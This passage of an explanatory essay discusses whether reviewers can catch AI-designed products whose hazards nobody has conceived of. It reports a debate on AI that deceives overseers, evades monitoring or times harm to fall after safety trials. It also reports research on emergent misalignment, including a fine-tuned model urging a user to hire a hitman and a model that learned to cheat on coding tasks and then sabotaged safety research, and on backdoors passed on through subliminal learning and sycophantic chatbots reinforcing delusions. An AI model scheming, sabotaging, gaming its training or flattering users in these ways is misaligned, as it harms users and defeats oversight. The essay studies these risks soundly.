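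Several commenters replied that the essay misdescribes Christiano's claim. He claims that checking a piece of work is easier than producing work of the same complexity, not that checking is easy. One commenter said a refrigerator's hidden faults matter little unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than finding them. Others pointed out that people benefit enormously from relying on work they could not do themselves, and that popular products often contain clever ideas their buyers never notice.

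The commenters have a point, since Christiano's published statement compares the difficulty of checking work with that of producing it. But that comparison is weak reassurance for a reviewer with limited time. Suppose that designing the battery additive would take human chemists 100,000 hours and checking it thoroughly would take 10,000. Checking would take a tenth of the time, but a team with 1,000 hours still couldn't do it.

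Computer scientists make this idea precise with a class of problems called NP. Roughly, a problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however hard it is to find one. A large sudoku puzzle is an example. In the discussion under the essay, one participant argued that most real problems are not like this. A shopper looking for the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values could not write a program to recognize it, because she doesn't know her own values well enough. Another participant replied that choosing a refrigerator is not a mathematical problem, so asking whether it belongs to NP is a mistake. Either way, checking that a product harms nothing people value is much more like judging the refrigerator than checking a sudoku solution.

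Even a well-defined check can fail when people carry it out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be colored with four colors so that no neighboring countries share a color. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the error.

A commenter on the essay described one way that making something can be easier than checking it. The maker can use methods they understand, while the checker has to assess whatever they are given. For example, a cautious chemist who needs a refrigerant can choose a compound with a long record of use, but a reviewer of AI-generated designs may be given a compound unlike anything in that record.

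Another commenter pointed out that a good reviewer asks for an explanation or a simpler version when something is too hard to follow. The dangerous outputs are those the reviewer feels sure about but has misjudged, and the commenter expects these to be rare. Asking for explanations should help with strange designs, but it would have been little use with CFCs, simple molecules that chemists thought they understood completely. Rejecting everything nobody can fully explain would catch more dangerous outputs, but it would also discard many of the results that make a superhuman system worth having.

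To review a product for unknown hazards, someone has to think of a possible harm and then find out whether the product causes it. For more than 40 years, no one thought of the harm CFCs might cause. Checking for it then took Molina and Rowland about four months. Checking the hypothesis was much easier than coming up with it, as Christiano would expect. But a reviewer has to do both, so his rule that checking is easier than making can be true of almost every domain even if unconceived hazards are hard to find.

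Christiano also partly accepts premise 4. His list of difficulties includes bad actions whose consequences people could not recognize for many years. By then, the world might be too complex for people to judge whether the consequences were good or bad. He does not think this makes disaster certain, and he has more faith than Yudkowsky in learning from experiments along the way.

### What falling accident rates can show

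Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on the fusion scenario. He took Wentworth to be arguing that nobody can guarantee that an AI used as a tool will never cause harm, and thought this too obvious to mention, since the same is true of a knife. In his view, an argument for worrying about a risk should show that it is likely and severe enough to matter.

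Wentworth replied that his point was about design rather than guarantees. He described a bomber whose levers for the wing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Pilots could not have solved the problem by being careful, because somebody would eventually confuse the two levers. Some table saws likewise stop when the blade touches skin, so even careless users keep their fingers. The designers of an AI system need to succeed only once if they deal with a danger themselves, whereas leaving it to users creates another chance of failure with every use.

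Shah found this clearer but doubted that serious mistakes are inevitable. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people have learned how accidents happen and taken more care with dangerous technology. Programmers already use software tools to find errors they would otherwise miss, and AI systems could help in the same way. If the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents may stay small however long people use the technology.

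The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 percent in the first year. If it stays at 1 percent, the chance of at least one accident within a century is about 63 percent. If it instead falls by a tenth every year, the chance of ever having one is a little under 10 percent.

But people can learn from an accident only if they know it happened and have some idea of the cause. A plane crash meets both conditions within hours or days. A worker who died of mesothelioma 40 years after leaving an asbestos factory would not have appeared in the factory's accident figures. Those figures could have improved every year while the fibers that would later kill workers accumulated in their lungs. Falling accident rates are therefore good evidence that people get better at preventing sudden, recognizable harm, but much weaker evidence about harm that takes decades to appear.

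Shah's first objection still stands because the four premises show only that such harms are possible, not that they are probable. Another participant noted that pilots confused the two levers so often because they were next to each other, and that no one knows how close an AI system's dangerous uses are to its ordinary ones. A further reply suggested that a better comparison would be a panel with many dials, where a certain combination extends the flaps but also retracts the wheels if another switch is wrong during one particular hour of the week. The people who wrote the instructions had never noticed this. The comparison illustrates well how a harm could show no sign during review, but someone would still have to find out how many such combinations the panel has.

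### Accident and intent

The harms of CFCs, thalidomide, lead and asbestos were unintended side effects of substances that have no goals, even where companies knew about some of the harms and concealed them. Much of the writing on AI risk, including most of Yudkowsky's list, is about a different danger, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and deceives the people in charge of it.

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth argues that an AI could wipe out humanity without any such deception. People have driven many plants to extinction by building where they grew, without planning to kill them. Similarly, someone who monitored an AI's reasoning for hostile plans might find none, because the AI was pursuing some large project and not thinking about people.

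A commenter named leogao distinguished three possibilities, which apply to smaller harms as well:

- **The AI intends the harm**, perhaps because it would otherwise be shut down, and tries to get around the people monitoring it.
- **The AI foresees the harm but does not care about it.** People could learn of the danger if they had a reliable way to get the system to report what it knows.
- **The AI does not foresee the harm.** It may have been careless, or the harm may have been unforeseeable even for a system that was trying its best to protect people.

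The historical cases are closest to the last of these, although some manufacturers behaved more like the AI that foresees harm and does not care. Even an honest AI system that shares people's values could cause harm it had not foreseen, because it too may lack a concept of the hazard.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks an AI is much less likely to seize power if it isn't thinking about deception. People would be watching for attempts to take control, so an AI that succeeded would probably have worked out what they might notice. People could also ask the AI every few minutes whether they would be happy with the results of its latest plan. Wentworth answered that this question misses effects that people would not notice but would be unhappy about if they did. Shah agreed with Shlegeris. While people can still switch an AI off, it has to avoid all the easier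 plans that would make them suspicious, and he finds it hard to see how it could do that without considering their reactions.

Shlegeris and Shah make a reasonable case about takeovers, which people would resist, but their reasoning does not apply to ordinary side effects, because people don't resist a harm they haven't thought of. CFCs spread through the world's air for decades with the approval of everyone involved, and no one had to deceive anyone about ozone. A battery additive that weakened concrete could spread the same way.

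None of the four premises requires intent, but intent changes how much work each has to do:

| Premise | If the harm is accidental | If the AI intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The output works through facts evaluators do not know | Makes unforeseen side effects more likely | Useful to the AI but unnecessary, since ordinary sabotage may be enough |
| Side effects run through such facts | Necessary, unless they come from known facts that nobody has combined | Unnecessary, because the harm is the purpose |
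| Evaluators can flag only harms they can formulate or are already measuring | Necessary | Unnecessary, because the AI can also hide familiar harms |
| The harm is serious and shows no sign during review | Depends on the product and on how long people test it | The AI can arrange it |

Intent affects premise 4 most. A chemical's latency doesn't depend on the length of the safety trial, so a longer trial has a fair chance of revealing the harm. An AI that wanted to cause damage could learn how long the trial lasts and delay the damage until afterwards. Point 31 of *AGI Ruin* is that people cannot rely on an AI's behavior to reveal what it wants to hide. But evaluators have a concept of sabotage and can look for it, however skillfully an AI conceals it. A deliberate flaw in a program is therefore usually a known kind of hazard that is hard to find, so past cases of unconceived hazards are a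 poor guide to it.

Training and selection can also favor hidden harms without any intent on the AI's part. A system trained on human ratings also learns the raters' mistakes, which Yudkowsky points out are regular and predictable. Suppose such a system proposes 100 refrigerants, ten of which damage something that nobody measures. A company that picked one at random would have a 10 percent chance of choosing a harmful one. But if the property that causes the damage also raises scores on the company's tests, the ten highest-scoring compounds could all be harmful. The inertness of CFCs was such a property, since it made them safe indoors but also let them reach the ozone layer.

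## Harms of AI systems that were named only after they appeared

AI systems have surprised the people who build them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice in a photograph could make an image-recognition program mislabel it, for example by calling a school bus an ostrich. Researchers knew such programs made mistakes, but few expected the mistakes to be so easy to cause. Language models have since behaved in stranger ways. The four questions help identify which of these surprises came from a missing concept.

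### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on a small set of examples to teach it a particular task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every reply in the training data was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw.

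On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the team expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised one bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them feel woozy, and suggested that another user hire a hitman to kill her husband. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. The team had first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

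Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also mostly disappeared when the insecure code was the same but the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. A reviewer who inspected only the code therefore could not have distinguished the harmful training set from the nearly harmless one.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. According to Jan Betley, quoted in *On emergent misalignment*, a collection of early reactions, the team had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behavior. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether they were misaligned.

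Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humanity. Their ratings are better evidence than the many later claims online that the effect was obvious, because they did not know the outcome. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted the effect. One commenter had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others, but this was too general for anyone to work out what to test.

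The original experiment was artificial, but Evans describes two more realistic cases. Researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during otherwise standard training, and the model later tried to sabotage safety research. The company also found malicious tendencies in some of its "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous requests so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic does not release these models, but staff had been using them in development, unaware of the problem.

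Later studies disagree about how mysterious the effect is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing the format of the training data but not its content cut the effect by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced the effect but found it fragile. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further corruption, but shortening the good answers to the length of the bad ones removed much of this apparent recovery.

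Fine-tuning can lead a model to give misaligned answers even when the training data is not malicious. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on odd aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of a model's coherent answers were misaligned.

Developers would like to predict such effects before they train a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading AI models whether a given set of training data would make a given model worse in a particular way. On a test where guessing would score 50 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0. A forecaster built for the task scored 69.7. All the questions were about 16 named failures, such as deception and flattery, so even a perfect score would not show that a forecaster could predict a failure no one had described.

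Common remedies can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three of them: mixing in harmless data, retraining on good examples, and telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable in that setting. The treated models did well on ordinary tests but still misbehaved when a conversation resembled the bad training data. Evans describes an experiment in which a model was trained on recipes, and only the seafood dishes contained poison. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Few testers would think to ask about the sea, and an average over many questions can hide such a change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise finds that low overall rates can conceal large shifts in particular behaviors.

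### Subliminal learning

Companies often train one model on text that another model has written, after filtering out anything objectionable. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that the second model can pick up a trait of the first from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

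1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student model often names the teacher model's favorite animal. In the best-known example, a student trained on about 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls chose owls around 60 percent of the time, according to 80,000 Hours. The preference carried over when both models came from the same base model, the starting point from which developers make different versions. Number sequences from one of OpenAI's GPT models did not pass the preference on to Meta's Llama.

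Researchers still dispute how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small models. They counted a success when a student favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured the rise in the probability of naming it:

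| Teacher and student | Median rise among successes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 0.8 |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by retraining a whole model, but their model was much smaller.

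A fondness for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have used the same route to transfer backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a particular behavior. The paper also points out that the animal experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal. Its method identifies the acquired trait from changes in the student's weights, without using the training data. In 2024, a careful reviewer could have read every number in such a data set and found nothing wrong.

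### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might be dangerous for people prone to delusions. He had tried them himself and calls the idea a "gut feeling" in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *Chatbots and delusions* also describes the concern as speculation at the time. Reports of chatbot-related delusions rose sharply from April 2025, after a faulty ChatGPT update, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. The press called the pattern "AI psychosis".

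Most reported cases begin with everyday use, as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Echo Chamber of One*. The person gradually comes to believe that they have uncovered a hidden truth, or that the chatbot is conscious or in love with them, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates.

Much of this hazard was already familiar. AI researchers had a word, sycophancy, for models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and had traced it partly to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Psychiatrists had long used the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* adds that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century. Au Yeung and colleagues think the new element is a technology that helps to build the delusion,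 reply by reply.

Making chatbots truthful might not prevent delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs every piece of evidence correctly. Even this user can become confident of something false if the chatbot presents only the true facts that support it.

The number of people affected is hard to estimate. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate has no comparison group. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, but people who come forward are not a representative sample.

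In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another AI model to judge the result. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviors, such as endorsing the user's false belief, 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose harmful passages. Newer and larger models were not consistently better across the behaviors.

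When users expressed suicidal thoughts, AI replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this to 41.1 percent, so a safety test that uses only short conversations will underestimate the danger.

None of this proves that chatbots cause psychosis. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that an encouraging reply may do no more harm than the alternatives, because contradicting a delusion often fails too. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish causation. Østergaard is "quite certain" of a causal link but says researchers still have to test it.

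### The four questions for AI harms

| Harm and date | Endpoint known? | Pathway known? | Usable test? | Alarm raised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, before 2025 | Yes, malicious answers | No | Yes, asking the fine-tuned model ordinary questions | Only in very general terms |
| Subliminal learning, before 2025 | Yes, unwanted traits | No | Only for traits that testers thought to ask about | Apparently not |
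| Chatbot-reinforced delusions, before August 2023 | Yes | In part, through sycophancy | Yes, long simulated conversations | Apparently not |
| Chatbot-reinforced delusions, from August 2023 | Yes | Yes, as a hypothesis | Yes | Yes, by Østergaard |

Emergent misalignment surprised nearly everyone, but it does not quite fit the definition of an unconceived hazard, because a company that asked every fine-tuned model a standard set of safety questions could have found the basic effect within hours, without any idea of the cause. The version that appears only when someone mentions the sea would have been much harder to find.

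Subliminal learning is a better example of a harm that went unrecognized because no concept of it existed. The natural precaution was to inspect the training data, but inspection reveals nothing. Training a model on lists of numbers gave nobody a reason to ask it about animals. A general safety test would still catch a student model that had become openly malicious, so the example applies best to traits that no test covers.

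Of these harms, the delusions fit the pattern least well, because a psychiatrist described the danger about 20 months before reports surged. That warning went largely unheeded, like the warnings about lead in 1925.

### A superhuman result that is easy to check

None of these harms came from superhuman output. Writing malicious advice or flattery takes no special ability, and the number lists looked ordinary. There is a clearer example in mathematics of AI output beyond what experts had managed.

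The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are built from formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a map might turn three numbers, x, y and z, into three others. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

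In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The three outputs, as Baez (2026) gives them, are:

y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³

3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y

2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm at once. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by hand. For example, xy is −3/2 for the second input, so the first output is 9/16 − 13/16, or −1/4. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Ramos,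 Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

The check settles whether the conjecture is false because that question is entirely about the formulas, but it does not cover what happens when people use the result. For example, a correctly proved method for quickly factoring very large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers. Cryptographers already know about that danger, but a proof checker would also accept a theorem with a harmful use that nobody had thought of, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

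### What a clean record would show

Drugs, materials and devices designed by AI are more likely than theorems to cause unforeseen harm, because people swallow them, build with them and throw them away. A lack of such harm so far would be weak evidence of safety, because most of these products have not been in use for long.

Of six harms from past products, only two were recognized within five years: the poisoning of workers by tetraethyl lead and the birth defects from thalidomide. The cancers from DES, mesothelioma from asbestos, ozone loss from CFCs and lower intelligence from leaded gasoline each took about 30 years or more to recognize.

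Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI-designed material carries a serious hazard nobody has thought of, and that a third of such hazards become apparent within five years. After five years without any reported harm, she should lower her estimate only to about 7 percent. These six harms are not a random sample, so the true share that appears early could be higher, and five years without reported harm would then be stronger evidence of safety.

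A lack of reported harm is also stronger evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a building material, because users can post a chatbot's disturbing reply online the same day, while a material might damage its surroundings slowly.

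## Whether AI assistants can supply the missing concept

An evaluator who has no concept of a hazard could ask an AI assistant what might go wrong. The assistant may know of the hazard and be able to explain it. It may contain the relevant information but never report it in terms that people understand. Or it may know no more about the hazard than the evaluator does. Each possibility has a counterpart in the history of the ozone layer:

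| What the AI assistant has | Closest historical case |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that it can explain | CFCs from 1970 to 1973, when most of the facts were in print but in separate fields |
| Information that it does not report in understandable terms | The ozone hole before 1985, when a satellite recorded low readings and scientists apparently took them for errors |
| No knowledge of the hazard | CFCs in 1935, when nobody had the measurements or the chemistry |

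The satellite is a rough comparison because it only stored its readings, whereas an AI system might use what it knows to choose a design without mentioning that knowledge in its answers.

### Joining facts from separate fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a new medical hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He developed it without examining a patient or running an experiment. A few papers reported that people with Raynaud's had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *EpiphaNet* explains that Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help.

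Swanson called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. Doctors in Albany soon tested his fish oil hypothesis in a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted this as support for the method. The trial was small, but it showed that reading alone could produce a hypothesis worth testing.

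Computers can search for such links, but they find far too many. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediate terms, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined statistical measure put it 1,512th. At four months per idea, the time Molina and Rowland needed for CFCs, someone working down the first list would have reached fish oil after about 340 years.

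Language models can help by judging whether a link makes sense. Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, add one to an older search program that detects only that terms appear together, which may mean nothing biologically. In Google's Co-Scientist, several copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked it for existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia. Cancer specialists chose five of its suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. When the team asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, one of the three they tested also inhibited the cells.

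Co-Scientist also generated hypotheses about how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis was that this DNA uses the tails of various viruses to get into new hosts. A research group had already reached the same conclusion in experiments it had not yet published.

Other systems have had similar results. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes its system, also called Robin, as automating the main intellectual steps of research. The system proposed ripasudil for a common cause of blindness. Doctors already used the drug, but nobody had suggested it for that disease. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that GPT-4 proposed 12 drug combinations for breast cancer, and that the drugs in three of them worked better together than those in the comparison combinations.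 In a second round, three of four combinations showed positive synergy, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

These successes are encouraging for safety review, because a side effect is also a link between a substance and an outcome. But in every case, people had told the system which disease or puzzle to work on, and a reviewer looking for a hazard that no one has thought of yet cannot name the outcome to look for.

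### What an assistant could have said about CFCs in 1971

By 1971, an AI system with access to every scientific journal could have found most of the separate links between CFCs and ozone loss. If a reviewer had asked where the gas from spray cans ends up, the system might have suggested that it rises into the stratosphere and releases chlorine there.

This chain is longer than Swanson's, which needed only the properties of blood to connect fish oil with Raynaud's. An important measurement was also missing, since Lovelock had not yet shown that CFCs had spread around the world. An honest assistant could therefore have offered a hypothesis, outlined the calculation and asked for someone to measure the gas far from any factory. That would have been valuable, perhaps saving two or three years while production was growing quickly.

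The reviewer would still have had to pick this warning out from others the same system might have given, such as that CFCs collect in body fat, harm soil or turn into an acid in clouds. All of these could have sounded at least as plausible to someone who knew nothing about the stratosphere.

### Models that stop at a certain year

Asking a current AI model to predict the danger of CFCs doesn't show that it could have foreseen the danger, because its training data covers the ozone hole. Telling it to ignore everything after 1971 doesn't solve the problem because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly connected to the question.

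Some researchers therefore train models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of English published before 1931. It proposes testing whether such models can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after their cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model whose training text ends that year.

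A similar model could test how foreseeable a hazard was:

1. Train a model on texts published up to the end of 1973, just before Molina and Rowland finished their paper.
2. Ask it what harm could follow from releasing large amounts of each of 50 substances, without mentioning ozone. Include some that later proved harmless.
3. Have judges record where the true hazard appears on each list and how many false ones come before it.
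4. Repeat the test with earlier cutoffs to find the year in which the hazard first appears.

Asking a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date would be fairer than asking historians, who already know which facts matter. If a model with a 1971 cutoff ranked ozone loss near the top of a list of possible hazards, the claim that nobody could have known then would look much weaker. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a better model might have succeeded.

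Nobody seems to have run this test on CFCs, and a suitable model would be hard to build. *GPT-1964*, trained on texts from 1900 to 1964, is fairly close in date, but its developer warns that it is "mostly useless" because it learned mainly from newspapers. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American copyright still covers later works, including nearly all the relevant ozone research.

Later facts also get into the training data through modern introductions, footnotes and misdated documents. Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. A leaked sentence about spray cans and ozone could invalidate the CFC test.

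Attempts to get AI models to rediscover known scientific concepts have mostly failed so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model developed by Michael Hla and trained on texts from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that had helped lead physicists to quantum theory. One output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model usually just imitated the language of its period.

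These failures, including the failure to discover relativity, are poor evidence of what the best current systems can do, because the historical models are very weak. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent, Luo and colleagues report 35.6 percent for the 1930 model and 27.9 percent for their own model. A modern model less than a third the size of the 1930 one scored 51.6 percent.

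### Whether people act on the help

An assistant can supply a concept only if the evaluator takes the concept seriously. William Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by showing people AI-written criticisms of summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the criticisms helped people find about 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. But the tasks were fairly simple, and a reader can check a summary against the original text, whereas there is no equivalent way to check a warning about how concrete will behave in 30 years.

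Later studies are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people difficult questions and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 percent of them correctly. Showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

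The same paper reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people and a model together did better than either alone. Part of the benefit probably came from people who knew things the model did not. This advantage in knowledge shrinks as models improve, and nobody has it for a hazard that no one has thought of yet.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people often ignored a correct answer they were shown. On questions about deception where the model's top answer was wrong but another on its short list was right, only 11 percent of those who chose from the list picked the right one. An assistant that included the true hazard in a list of ten could likewise have little effect.

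### Knowledge that the AI does not report

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It controls a vault full of machinery and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the video shows the diamond still there at the end.

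The danger is a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks perfect. But to predict that video, the system probably had to work out what the thief would do, so it contains the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is getting that information out.

An obvious approach is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on cases in which they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

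- **The direct translator** finds out what the system has concluded about the diamond and reports it.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

An AI system trained to answer questions might report what it knows, or it might act as a "human simulator" and report what people would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, which they do in every training case, so adding more cases of the same kind cannot separate them. Their answers differ when what people see misleads them, which is when an honest answer matters. Training might even favor the human simulator, because the system's internal description of the world may be very hard to translate into ordinary language. The Alignment Research Center invited solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, but none solved the problem in general.

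The diamond example is easier than an unconceived hazard in one way, because everyone knows what theft is and can ask about it. No reviewer would have asked about the battery additive and concrete. A direct translator could still help, because people can ask about familiar injuries without knowing how they would happen. In 1935 a reviewer could have asked, "Will this gas give more people skin cancer?" If an AI system had somehow known about the ozone layer, an honest yes would have been enough to start an investigation. This approach fails only when people also have no word for the injury, as was nearly the case with mesothelioma.

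An answer can also be correct but of little use. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) points out that a computer can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, though human experts did not yet understand it. Mathematicians can accept such a proof while they study it, but a safety reviewer has no program that can confirm an equally obscure warning.

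### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People can sometimes learn a concept from an AI system even if nobody can put it into words. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), searched the chess version of AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have. They looked in its internal representations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and set aside those that also appeared in human games. They then kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which ruled out most of the candidates.

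Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that involved the chosen ideas, studied AlphaZero's own moves in similar positions, and tried to solve a new set of positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new set than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, it is the best evidence so far that experts can learn from a machine a concept their field lacks.

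Safety reviewers would find this method harder to use. AlphaZero can supply any number of positions with a good move for each, but a reviewer learning to recognize a new kind of hazard would need many examples of products that have it. By the time anyone had collected those examples, someone would already have conceived of the hazard. Simulated examples might help, but only if the simulation included the unknown pathway.

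John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose new words instead. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), they argue that existing words will often describe a machine's concepts badly because those concepts differ from people's. They add a made-up word to a language model and adjust only the numbers that represent it, using examples of what it should mean. Their first words controlled the length of the model's answers and how much they varied. In a later paper with Oyvind Tafjord, they prompted models to explain new words in plain English. Some explanations made the model behave as intended but would have meant something quite different to a person.

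The experiments show that the technique works, but not yet that it can reveal a new hazard, because the first words stood for things people already understood. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that scientists invent terms together as they deal with unforeseen problems and that AI systems take no part in that community, so he would expect the technique to struggle. Women who began to speak of sexual harassment in the 1970s already knew the experience and needed a name for it, whereas people given a machine's concept would have the name first and would have to find out what it refers to.

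### Hazards that the AI has not considered

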